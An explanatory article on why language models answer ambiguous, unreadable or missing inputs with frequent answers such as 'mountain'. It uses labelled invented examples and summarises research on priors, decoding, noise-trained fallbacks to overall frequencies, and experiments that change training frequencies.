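# Prior-driven guessing in language models: why ambiguous prompts get frequent answers such as "mountain"

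## What it means to guess from a prior

Prior-driven guessing is a common behaviour of language models. When a model can extract little or nothing from an input, it often answers anyway, with an answer that was common in its training text. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants are language models trained further to answer people. Usually the question determines the answer. When it does not, or when the model misses information in the question that would determine it, the model's general expectations about such questions decide the output.

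Take a picture typed with a few slashes and spaces:

```
    /\
   /  \
```

Suppose someone shows a model a drawing of two slanted lines that meet at the top, asks "what does this show?" and gets the answer "mountain". (This exchange and the numbers attached to it below are invented for illustration.) The answer is sensible, but we can tell very little from it about how the model got there. The lines do look like a mountain, but "mountain" would also be a fair guess about a simple line drawing one had never seen. Distinguishing these two explanations takes a few terms from probability and some idea of how a model gets from an input to a word.

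### From scores to a word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and a difference of 0.69 makes one token about twice as probable as another.

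A decoding method then chooses a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart that can land anywhere on a line divided into one piece per word, where a word with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line. Lowering the temperature lengthens the long pieces before the throw, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and raising it makes the pieces more equal.

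Training adjusts the model's probabilities to match, as closely as possible, how the texts in the training data continue. That objective doesn't refer to the world outside the text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the probability a model gives an answer before it takes the particular input into account. The likelihood is how probable that input would be if the answer were true. The posterior is the probability of the answer after taking the input into account. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each answer's prior by its likelihood, then scaling the products so that they add up to 100%. If more evidence arrives, the posterior serves as the prior for the next update.

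Suppose the slashes can only be a mountain, a house or a tent, and the model's prior odds for these are 12 to 8 to 1. The likelihood for each answer is the share of people's typed drawings of that object that look like this one. It is perhaps 30% for mountains (many have several peaks), 10% for houses (most have walls) and 60% for tents.

| Answer | Prior weight | Likelihood of this shape | Product | Posterior |
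|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72% |
| house | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 16% |
| tent | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12% |

The likelihoods happen to add up to 1 here, but they need not, because each describes a different set of drawings.

Tent fits the shape twice as well as mountain but still comes last because its prior is so low. Its share was 1 in 21, or about 5%, before the shape was considered, and more than doubled afterward. To overtake mountain, tent would need a likelihood more than 12 times mountain's. That is impossible while mountain's likelihood is 0.3, since no probability exceeds 1. Mountain's likelihood would have to fall below one twelfth, or about 0.08, so a closer resemblance to a tent would not be enough. In practice, the drawing would need some detail that mountains almost never have, such as a door flap.

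Models sometimes carry out something close to this calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented small worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior and every probability it needed, then compared the posterior it gave with the exact one. Models that answered straight away drifted far from the correct figures after a few experiments. The newer ones often ranked the right class first but gave it too much or too little probability. Models that offered a reasoning phase came very close to the exact posterior when it was switched on.

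*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this without asking models for probabilities. The researchers built 25 prediction tasks from physical formulas. In every worked example, two inputs had the same value, so only the variable names indicated which input played which role. The models' predictions followed the names, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relation. When the researchers replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the contradicting examples as their number grew. Four of the five models behaved consistently with Bayesian updating.

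Bayes' rule describes well how expectation and evidence trade off, but it poorly predicts the exact percentages in a quick one-word reply. Explaining the mountain example requires only the trade-off.

### How a 72% probability becomes the same answer every time

Suppose the 72% is exactly right and the model is given a hundred pictures of this shape. On average, 72 of them show mountains, 16 show houses and 12 show tents. Greedy decoding outputs "mountain" every time, so it is right about 72 times and never identifies a house or a tent.

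Sampling would keep the proportions, giving about 72 "mountain" answers, 16 "house" and 12 "tent". But all hundred pictures look the same to the model, so it is no more likely to answer "tent" when the picture shows a tent. Its expected accuracy is 0.72² + 0.16² + 0.12², or about 56%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises "mountain" from 72% to about 93% of the answers. Anyone who counts answers will therefore tend to overestimate the probability the model gave the most common one.

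Whether always giving the most probable answer is a fault depends on the task. Aboulalaâ argues for sampling: if a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, a model that always writes it over-represents it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a model whose task is to predict should put all its probability on the most probable answer, because always choosing that answer makes the fewest errors. A writer who wants a hundred varied story openings needs sampling, to keep the proportions. A person who wants to know what one picture shows is better off with the single best guess, which is right 72% of the time, against 56% for sampling, though the guess alone doesn't show the 28% chance that it is wrong. Wagner and Abend propose that the model state the probabilities as part of its answer. They concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning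 that answers a model rates at 72% are not right 72% of the time.

The most probable meaning may also lose to a less probable one because several phrases can name the same thing and split its probability. If the 72% for mountain were spread evenly over five wordings that begin with different tokens, each would have 14.4%, and greedy decoding would choose "house", which has 16% in a single wording.

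Language models give lopsided answers even when many answers are correct. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category, with the temperature set to 1. Everest made up 96% of the answers to "name a mountain", though any mountain would have been correct. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, whereas 31% of American students in an older survey gave oak first. Greedy decoding cannot explain these figures, since the requests specified sampling, so much of the lopsidedness must already be in the models' probabilities.

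Greedy decoding also makes models' answers more alike. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, which requests greedy decoding, though only 58 of the 105 services honoured the setting. Models that had sampled unusual answers now gave answers closer to those of the other models. WizardLM-2's typical answer, for example, became about four times as probable under the other models' pooled answers.

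Explicit instructions do not reliably undo this. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models given target proportions for their answers tended to give the single response with the highest target. As the experimenters varied the proportions, the models switched abruptly from one response to another. When asked, the models could work out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they had more trouble doing it.

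A model can also favour an answer that isn't a common word. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) covers logic puzzles with several valid solutions. If a solver picked between two valid solutions with equal probability over 32 requests, the more frequent one would make up about 57% of its valid answers on average. For the six models tested, that share was 21 to 42 percentage points higher. The order in which a model searches for solutions strongly influenced which one it repeated in these puzzles, so a repeated answer is weak evidence that training frequency produced it.

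### Ambiguous, unreadable and missing inputs

"Mountain" can come out of three situations that look identical to someone who sees only the answer.

An ambiguous input fits more than one answer, and even an ideal reader would need more information to tell which is correct. The bare slashes, for example, could be a mountain, a tent, a roof or an arrowhead.

An unreadable input contains enough information for a capable reader to settle the answer, but this particular model extracts little of it. For example, any camper would recognize a tent in a larger drawing with a door flap, pegs and guy ropes. The model receives the drawing as a long run of tokens and may recover little more than the presence of some slanted strokes. Early results on ASCII art, or pictures made of typed characters, show how wide this gap could be. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which language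 models reached 8% accuracy and humans 94%. Those models are long out of date, but the human score shows that the drawings were readable.

When an input is missing, the model receives no picture because the user forgot to paste it or the software dropped it.

Bayes' rule distinguishes ambiguous, unreadable and missing inputs by their likelihoods. When an input is ambiguous, the true likelihoods of several answers are close enough for the prior to matter. When it is unreadable, the true likelihoods are far apart, but the model's estimates of them are closer together. Suppose the detailed drawing is fifty times as probable for a tent as for a mountain, and the prior favors mountain by 12 to 1. A capable reader ends at about 4 to 1 for tent. A model that detects only slanted strokes has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it stays near 12 to 1 for mountain. When the input is missing, the likelihood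 is the same for every answer, so the posterior equals the prior (57% mountain, 38% house, 5% tent). In this limiting case, the model makes the same prediction every time.

The words "may" and "must" give an example of frequency mattering more when context is missing. "May" can express possibility ("it may rain") or permission ("you may go"). In ordinary text, about 83% of its uses express possibility, while 84% of the uses of "must" express obligation or something similar. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' handling of the two words correlated with these frequencies only without surrounding context. The effect was clear in models that predict the next word and weaker in models that fill in blanks.

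Telling the situations apart takes tests beyond the original question. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on four vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input through an image encoder. One model was shown a photograph of Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and placed it in Beijing. A follow-up question showed that it had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City, a far more famous palace. In another case, the photograph showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, and the model placed it on the East Coast of North America. The model confirmed the moth's name when asked, so recognition was not the problem. Both answers were confident and gave the wrong place, but the errors needed different fixes.

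Vo and colleagues also blurred and compressed images step by step until a model no longer recognised an object, which gave them failures with a known cause. They then trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure and used the predictions to choose between image repair, help with recognition, a rewritten question and an extra fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. This was a controlled stress test, and everyday failures will be messier, but a gain this large is a good reason not to treat all wrong guesses alike.

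### When the model has fewer answers than the question

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) shows that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the input. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only the 2016 film has one answer to give because it has no second reading available, even though the question itself is just as ambiguous.

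The researchers call the number of correct answers to a question its world ambiguity. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers to which a given model assigns a non-negligible probability, so it can't exceed world ambiguity. To measure model ambiguity, they used ambiguous questions and rewrites that spelled out each reading, and checked which of the expected answers each model reliably produced. Larger and more capable models covered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest stayed well below the full number.

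An answer can be in the set and still not come up. On a hand-checked collection of 100 questions, a method that sampled GPT-5.5 fifty times per question recovered on average 58% of the answers that the same model gave reliably once the question was explicit. There are therefore some valid answers that a model cannot give, and others that it can give but rarely does. Tang and colleagues built the hand-checked collection because the annotations behind such figures are imperfect.

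This adds another way to get "mountain" from the slashes. If a model has never connected that shape with tents, "tent" is missing from its set of answers, and weighing evidence better won't add it. If "tent" is in the set at 12%, greedy decoding hides it. A user who asks "could it be anything else?" may get "tent" from the second model but never from the first. Tang and colleagues also base a rule on the size of the set: abstain if it is empty, answer if it holds one answer, and ask for clarification if it holds more. Abstaining here means giving no answer because the model has no valid one, though in a wider sense the word covers both saying that the answer can't be determined and asking for more information.

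### Three kinds of frequency

Calling an answer "frequent" can mean at least three things: that the word is common in text, that it is a common answer to this kind of question, or that it is often true in the cases at hand. The most frequent answer often depends on which meaning is used. "House" is a more common English word than "mountain", but "mountain" could easily be the more common answer to a question about a peaked line drawing. If the drawings come from a camping shop's icon set, most of the peaked ones may be tents.

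Word frequency is a weak predictor of what models say. Parikh checked this against the census and found that the models' usual answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when asked to name a vegetable, models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers. Sampling in proportion to word frequency would have given the models' usual answer an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Frequency still had some influence below the top answer, since models tended to give the more common words in a category more often. Parikh concludes that frequency affects which answers are available, but something else determines which one models give most often.

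The test concerns words and doesn't show how often "carrot" follows a request for a vegetable in the training data. That frequency is closer to the prior as used here, because this prior applies to an answer to a particular kind of question. The weights of 12, 8 and 1 represent expectations about what simple drawings show, and they could not be taken from a list of word counts.

Text can also misrepresent the world systematically, because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. This mismatch is called reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens constantly but is rarely mentioned. Reporting bias can even make an unusual case more frequent in text than the usual one. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "green banana" is a more likely word pair than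 "yellow banana", since people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models showed the corresponding bias towards green. Models that learn from images as well as text handle colours better, because they can learn yellow and banana separately and combine them.

An answer's base rate is how often it is correct in a stated population of cases. It depends on the cases, not on the model. Suppose that of every 20 icons in the camping shop's set, 15 are tents, 4 are mountains and 1 is a house. Multiplying these counts by the same likelihoods as before gives 9 for tent, 1.2 for mountain and 0.1 for house. Tent is now the right answer for 87% of the icons with this shape, and mountain for 12%. A model that still uses its old prior will answer "mountain" and be wrong about seven times out of eight, even though it reads the shape as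 well as before.

### When the prior gives the best available guess

Answering from the prior is sound when the input carries no more usable information, the prior matches the base rate in the cases at hand, and some answer is better than none. For example, if a reader has to label a hundred peaked drawings from a general collection and every mistake is equally bad, the reader does best on average by labeling them all "mountain".

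Ma and colleagues' results show how much a good prior can help. In a second set of tests, they gave models real scientific data, sometimes with the variable names and sometimes without. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With five worked examples, the names raised the median R² by 0.34. With a hundred, the gain was 0.04, because by then the models could learn the patterns from the examples. With no examples, predictions were far better with the names than without them, but the median R² was still below zero, so general expectations alone did worse than always guessing the average.

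In the same tests, correct names attached to the wrong columns of numbers brought almost no gain (0.05), and names from an unrelated field made the predictions slightly worse than no names. In both conditions, the expectation belonged to other cases, as in the camping shop example. The remedy is a better prior for the population in question. Anyone who can estimate the model's prior can divide it out of the scores and substitute the correct base rate.

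A guess from an unreadable input is harder to judge because it can be reasonable and still wrong. If a model makes out only "some slanted strokes" in a drawing of a tent, "mountain" may well be its best available answer. But the drawing also has a door flap and guy ropes, and a capable reader would say "tent". Adjusting the prior would correct this answer only by accident, and would make answers worse for drawings that do show mountains. The model failed to read the drawing, so the useful fixes are a clearer picture or a model that can make it out.

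When a user asks what a picture shows but the picture is missing, the model can still rank possible answers by its prior, and "mountain" still comes first. Even if the user meant to send a picture of a mountain, that answer would not describe the picture, because the model never received it. The useful reply is that no picture arrived.

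## Why frequent answers win when the input cannot be read

The prior weights of 12, 8 and 1 for mountain, house and tent were assumed. A real model learns its weights in training, and common answers naturally end up with more weight than rare ones. It is less obvious why those weights should dominate when a drawing is unreadable, since a network could instead spread its probability evenly over all the answers or give a different odd answer to every garbled picture. The explanation lies partly in what training rewards and partly in how signals pass through a network. Frequency matters in both, though it accounts for fewer wrong answers than one might expect.

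### The best prediction when the context may be wrong

By minimizing the loss, training matches a model's probabilities to how texts continue. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 3.0 for 5%. If some of the input may be wrong, the probabilities with the lowest average loss account for that.

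Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, worked out what this means in a simple case. Their artificial text uses 1,024 symbols, and the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it, which serves as its context. During training they replaced each input symbol with a random one with probability *p* (15% in most runs), while the network still had to predict the true next symbol. Researchers add such noise to limit the damage when a network sees the same scarce text many times over. The best prediction is then

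*Q* = α*P* + (1 − α)π

*Q* is the distribution the network should give for the next symbol. *P* is the true distribution of next symbols after the context the network sees, if that context is genuine. The marginal, π, is how often each symbol occurs in the text overall, and α is the probability that the context is genuine.

The formula comes from averaging two cases, weighted by their probabilities. With probability α the context is genuine, and the next symbol follows *P*. With probability 1 − α the context is a random replacement. Every symbol is equally likely to be replaced, so the chance that the original was any particular symbol is that symbol's overall frequency. Averaging the next-symbol probabilities over all possible contexts, weighted by these frequencies, gives the overall next-symbol frequencies, π.

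The value of α comes from Bayes' rule:

α = (1 − *p*)π(*c*) / [(1 − *p*)π(*c*) + *pq*(*c*)]

Here *c* is the symbol the network sees, π(*c*) is how often it occurs in the text, and *q*(*c*) is how often the random replacement produces it. The type of noise appears only in α. In these experiments every symbol was equally likely as a replacement, yet the best prediction moved toward the frequencies in the text rather than toward equal probabilities. This is why a fallback favors common answers even when the noise doesn't favor any symbol.

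Suppose a model receives each drawing as one symbol for its most informative detail and has to name the object. The figures here are again invented. Overall, 57% of the drawings are of mountains, 38% of houses and 5% of tents. When the symbol is a genuine "door flap", the object is a tent 90% of the time and a house 10% of the time. The flap is the symbol for 4% of undamaged drawings, and noise also produces it 4% of the time, so α is 1 − *p*.

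| Chance that the flap is genuine (α) | tent | house | mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 85% | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 50% | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| 20% | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 0% | 5% | 38% | 57% |

"Mountain" becomes the most probable answer once α falls below about 37%. No drawing with a real flap shows a mountain, so all of the answer's probability comes from the possibility that the flap is not real.

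Noise weakens rare clues the most. If flaps occurred in only 0.4% of undamaged drawings while noise still produced them 4% of the time, α would be about 36% at the usual noise level of 15%, and "mountain" would narrowly win. Most flaps would then be noise, so giving them little weight would be correct.

Shin and Kim checked that trained networks do move toward the marginal. They measured the gap between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. On the most predictable of three artificial sources, training with replacement cut the gap between the network's predictions and the marginal from 5.31 to 3.57. It also raised the gap to the true continuations from 0.15 to 2.55, because the next symbol was nearly certain and any move toward the marginal lost information. On the least predictable source, the gap to the true continuations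 shrank from 0.60 to 0.30, because the marginal was already close to them and moving toward it offset some of the harm from memorizing the training text.

Noise that a network can recognize mainly affects the predictions made from that noise. In Shin and Kim's ten collections of real text, between 34% and 99.7% of the random replacements were tokens that never occurred in that collection. For such a token α is zero, so the best prediction at that position is the marginal, and predictions from genuine contexts barely change. The average weight on the marginal after a genuine context was at most 6% in real text, compared with 14% to 15% in the artificial text. Similarly, a model that can tell a garbled drawing from a good one lowers its loss by answering the garbled one from overall frequencies, without getting worse at reading good ones.

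These networks had at most 336 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the formula covers text in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. But the argument requires only some chance that the context is misleading, and ordinary training text contains misleading context, such as typing errors or typed drawings whose spacing a web page has collapsed. The formula does not give a figure for how much such damage changes a large model's predictions.

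### When the input is unlike anything in training

The formula covers kinds of damage that appeared in the training data. The training loss does not constrain the network's output on entirely new kinds of input, and many researchers expected erratic behavior there. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions instead tended to approach an "optimal constant solution" as inputs became less like the training data. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input.

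For an ordinary classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, the optimal constant solution gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training examples. This is the label version of π. A network that outputs these probabilities is less confident than usual, but its top label in the drawing example would always be "mountain".

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They tested the networks on altered or unfamiliar versions, such as blurred photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to distinguish its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability this classifier assigned to the correct source for the test examples. It is 0.5 if the classifier could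 not distinguish the two sets and 1 if it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions came closer to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks, which are common for images, and transformers, which most language models use.

Kang and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't always mean the inputs are hard to read. A test set made up of one familiar type of training example would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, so it would score high, yet the network would handle it well.

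Part of the trend could have a simpler explanation: unfamiliar inputs might just make all the logits smaller. The softmax would then produce flatter probabilities, which would resemble the label shares whenever the labels are about equally common. Kang and colleagues tested this with networks that predict both a number and its uncertainty. If the outputs were simply shrinking, the predicted uncertainty should shrink too, but it grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant solution requires.

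In the proposed mechanism, each layer multiplies the incoming signal by learned weights and adds a set of fixed numbers called biases. Training inputs produce signals that lie along relatively few directions in the network's internal space, and the weights come to respond mainly to those directions. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside them, so each multiplication removes some of it. The biases stay the same size whatever the input is, so after enough layers they mostly determine the output.

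Kang and colleagues measured the parts of this account separately in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. The more they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the weaker the signal became in the later layers. When they calculated what the network would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. A much larger image network showed the same weakening on sketches and artistic renditions.

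It is less settled why the constants should match the training averages. For a simplified type of network, Kang and colleagues proved that the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples that the network only just gets right. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution. In real networks, the match has been observed but not proved.

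The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network, produced stronger internal signals than normal images and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates toward the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles, and so treated the speckles as signs of age.

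The age example shows how easy it is to mistake a misreading for a default answer. A model might answer "mountain" to a garbled drawing by default, because too little signal survives and the constants determine the output. It might also give the same wrong answer because it misreads stray slashes as slopes.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews older results that seem to contradict the fallback altogether. Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely, so confidence can grow without limit far from the training data. The two sets of results probably concern different kinds of distance. Confidence grows this way when an input moves ever further in one direction, for example when every pixel value is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Rotating, blurring or sketching an object changes the pattern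 without making the values enormous, and the proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size. A garbled typed drawing is closer to these altered images, since it consists of ordinary characters in an unusual arrangement.

A network can only fall back on answers that its training included. A standard classifier is never trained with "cannot tell" as a correct label, so it never abstains when it reverts to a constant answer. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the photographs got noisier. Fine-tuning can similarly make "I don't know" a language model's default answer.

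### What language models fall back on

Kang and colleagues studied fairly small networks that choose a label or estimate a number. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the equivalent of label shares would be how often each token appears in its training text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar fallback in Pythia 410M, a small language model whose public training text makes tokens easy to count. The more uncertain the model was about the next token, the closer its probabilities came to the overall token frequencies.

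They also identified units in the last layer, which they call token frequency neurons, that help control this. Fixing one of these neurons at its average value noticeably changed the distance between the model's output and the token frequencies. One neuron behaved unexpectedly. When it became more active, common tokens became less probable and rare ones more probable, yet the output moved closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. If so, this neuron partly offset Pythia's existing bias toward frequent tokens.

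The model in this study was uncertain because some passages of ordinary text are hard to continue. Because the input was readable, the result is weaker evidence about unreadable drawings than we would get from a test that altered the input step by step, like the one with rotated digits.

Overall token frequencies also cannot explain "mountain", since a model that relied only on them would answer with a comma or a word like "the". The question must still affect the answer, even if the drawing does not. For language models, π is therefore better understood as the frequency of each answer given the parts of the input that the model can still use.

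Models seem to learn such frequencies in stages during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. It compared the probability each snapshot gave to a word in a sentence with simple counts from the model's training text. Early in training, the probabilities tracked how common the word was overall. Later they tracked how often it followed the preceding word, and then how often it followed longer runs of up to four words.

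These counts, together with the similarity in meaning between a word and its context, accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. During training, the probabilities also moved away from plain word frequency, and they moved further in larger models. A capable model therefore has many levels of expectation between "the most common word in English" and "the right answer for this drawing", and it loses only the most specific one when it cannot read the drawing.

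### Baseline and item-specific support

If frequent answers win because they start with an advantage, removing that advantage should let the correct answers win. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this on factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Their method relies on how a model computes a logit. After processing the prompt, the model has a final state, which is a long list of numbers. It also stores a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's list by the final state entry by entry and adds up the products.

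The final state for one question is the average final state over many questions plus a remainder specific to that question. Each token's logit therefore splits exactly into a baseline, which is the logit the token would get from the average state, and an item-specific part, which is what the question adds or subtracts.

Here is how this might look for a drawing of a tent, with invented numbers:

| | mountain | tent |
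|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 3 |
| Item-specific part, drawing read poorly | 1 | 2 |
| Total, drawing read poorly | 6 | 5 |
| Item-specific part, drawing read well | 1 | 4 |
| Total, drawing read well | 6 | 7 |

The drawing favors "tent" whether the model reads it well or poorly. After a poor reading, "mountain" is still about 2.7 times as probable as "tent", and a good reading reverses those odds.

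Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so the baseline acts roughly like the prior and the item-specific part like the likelihood. The match is loose because the baseline is an average over the questions the researchers used. It partly reflects those questions, and a different set would give somewhat different values.

Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions and examined the first token of each answer. The models answered between 14% and 28% of the questions correctly. In 66.9% to 82.1% of the failures, depending on the model, the wrong token had a higher baseline than the right one. Baselines were also higher for tokens that are common in text, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57. Ruscio and Thompson got similar results when they calculated the average state from unrelated text or from the failures alone.

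Part of this seemingly strong support for a frequency explanation comes from how the comparison works. The comparison includes the wrong token because the model chose it, and chosen tokens tend to have high baselines whatever the cause.

In the more informative test, Ruscio and Thompson removed the influence of frequency. They first added up the stored lists of all the tokens, giving common tokens positive weight and rare ones negative weight. They call the direction of this sum the frequency direction, and moving the final state along it tends to raise the scores of common tokens and lower those of rare ones. They then deleted this component from the final state. The models shifted toward less common tokens, but the right token came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of the former failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after random changes of the same size. In five models from the newer Qwen3 family,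 deleting the frequency direction did no better than a random change.

Strengthening the right token worked far better. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the final state's support for that token to the level typical of the model's successful answers, the token ranked first in 83% to 92% of the failures. The figure was lower in the Qwen3 models, from 47% in the smallest to 85% in the largest. This edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't serve as a remedy or reveal what originally went wrong. It does show that more support for the right token would usually have corrected the answer.

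Both results can hold with the invented numbers. Suppose frequency accounts for half a point of mountain's two-point baseline lead. Without that half point, "mountain" still beats "tent" by 5.5 to 5 when the drawing is poorly read. The rest of the lead may reflect other things, such as which objects people usually draw. Removing the effect of frequency also helps every other uncommon word, including wrong ones such as "wigwam". "Tent" still lacks the two points that a better reading of the drawing would have added.

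Ruscio and Thompson also found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. The right answer and its frequency were the same both times, so frequency cannot explain why one attempt failed. They copied the internal state of the successful attempt into the failed one about three quarters of the way through the network. The right token then came first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The failed attempts therefore lacked information about the particular fact in question. The gap is wide, although there were only 18 to 45 pairs of attempts per model.

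A model can extract some of that information and still answer wrongly because too little of it reaches the output. Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal states, to use the middle layers to pick the right token over up to eight plausible alternatives. When the model failed, the probe picked the right token 27% to 31% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels.

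These findings concern only the first token. Even after the edit that strengthened the correct first token, only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were correct. The questions were also legible, and the models had trouble recalling facts. A model that reads a drawing poorly should give "tent" too little support in much the same way, but nobody has run this analysis on drawings.

### Changing what a model has seen

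The studies of language models so far relate a model's behavior to frequencies already in its training text. Frequent things also differ from rare ones in other ways, so showing that frequency causes the behavior requires changing the frequencies while keeping everything else the same.

Tong, Bai and colleagues did this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) with 50 pairs of fictional people, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Each person appeared in 40 short training sentences. Some sentences linked the two people in a pair, say Ada and Ben, to two invented institutions, and the rest were about a neutral fact. At the lowest of five settings, each person appeared twice with each institution. At the highest, Ben appeared 28 times with the first institution and twice with the second, while Ada appeared twice with the first and 28 times with the second. The researchers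 then trained three models of about 3 billion parameters further on these sentences, restarting from the original version of each model for every setting.

In the test, the researchers gave the model short biographies of Ada and Ben and asked which of them fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help tell them apart, but other facts showed that the answer was Ada. The researchers measured how far the model leaned toward Ben when the shared institution was the one he had often appeared with, and again when it was the one Ada had often appeared with.

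Before the exposure became lopsided, the institution made almost no difference. At the highest exposure setting, switching from Ada's institution to Ben's multiplied the odds in Ben's favor by about 1.8 per token of the name in Ministral-3, 1.3 in Qwen2.5 and 1.07 in Llama-3.2. This preference grew with exposure in all three models, under each of three random seeds. Exposure therefore created the preference, though its size varied roughly tenfold between models.

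The names Ada and Ben appeared equally often overall, but how often each appeared with a particular cue changed. This fits the finding that word counts predict models' favorite answers poorly. It also suggests that "mountain" gains more from appearing near phrases such as "a simple drawing of" than from appearing often in general. Tong and colleagues gave finished models a little extra training, adjusting only their last layers, so their figures don't show how large such effects are after ordinary training.

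In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed models from the start of training and asked them comparison questions, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could answer by comparing areas, by naming the country it has seen more often, or by naming whichever one the question mentions first or last. At each stage of training, the researchers tested which of these strategies best predicted the model's choices.

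Models with 163 million parameters went through the strategies in a regular order. They first chose the country that was more frequent in the text they had seen so far. This tendency was strongest after about 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000. Next they chose by position in the question. They learned to compare correctly last, and only when at least 0.1% of the training data consisted of worked comparisons. With 1%, they went straight from choosing the more frequent country to comparing correctly.

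The popularity rule is a reasonable first guess because large countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62). A model can also learn how common a name is long before it learns any country's area.

To test whether frequency caused this first phase, Chan and colleagues retrained the small models on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The popularity phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also evened out the worked comparisons, and the models then learned the correct method sooner. One weakness of the experiment is that evening out the mentions meant selecting different documents, so the topics changed along with the frequencies.

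The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that learned from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each in one version that asked for the larger item and one that asked for the smaller. At the earliest available snapshot, popularity was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more popular choice is usually wrong. The model was therefore following popularity rather than early, partial knowledge of sizes. The evidence for these larger models is observational, since nobody retrained them on different text.

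The two smaller OLMo-2 models never learned to compare countries by area. They spent most of their training favoring an option for its position in the question instead of staying with the popular answer. A model that cannot work out an answer may therefore rely on something other than frequency, especially when the question lists the options. For example, a model could answer "mountain" to "Is this a tent or a mountain?" only because that option comes last.

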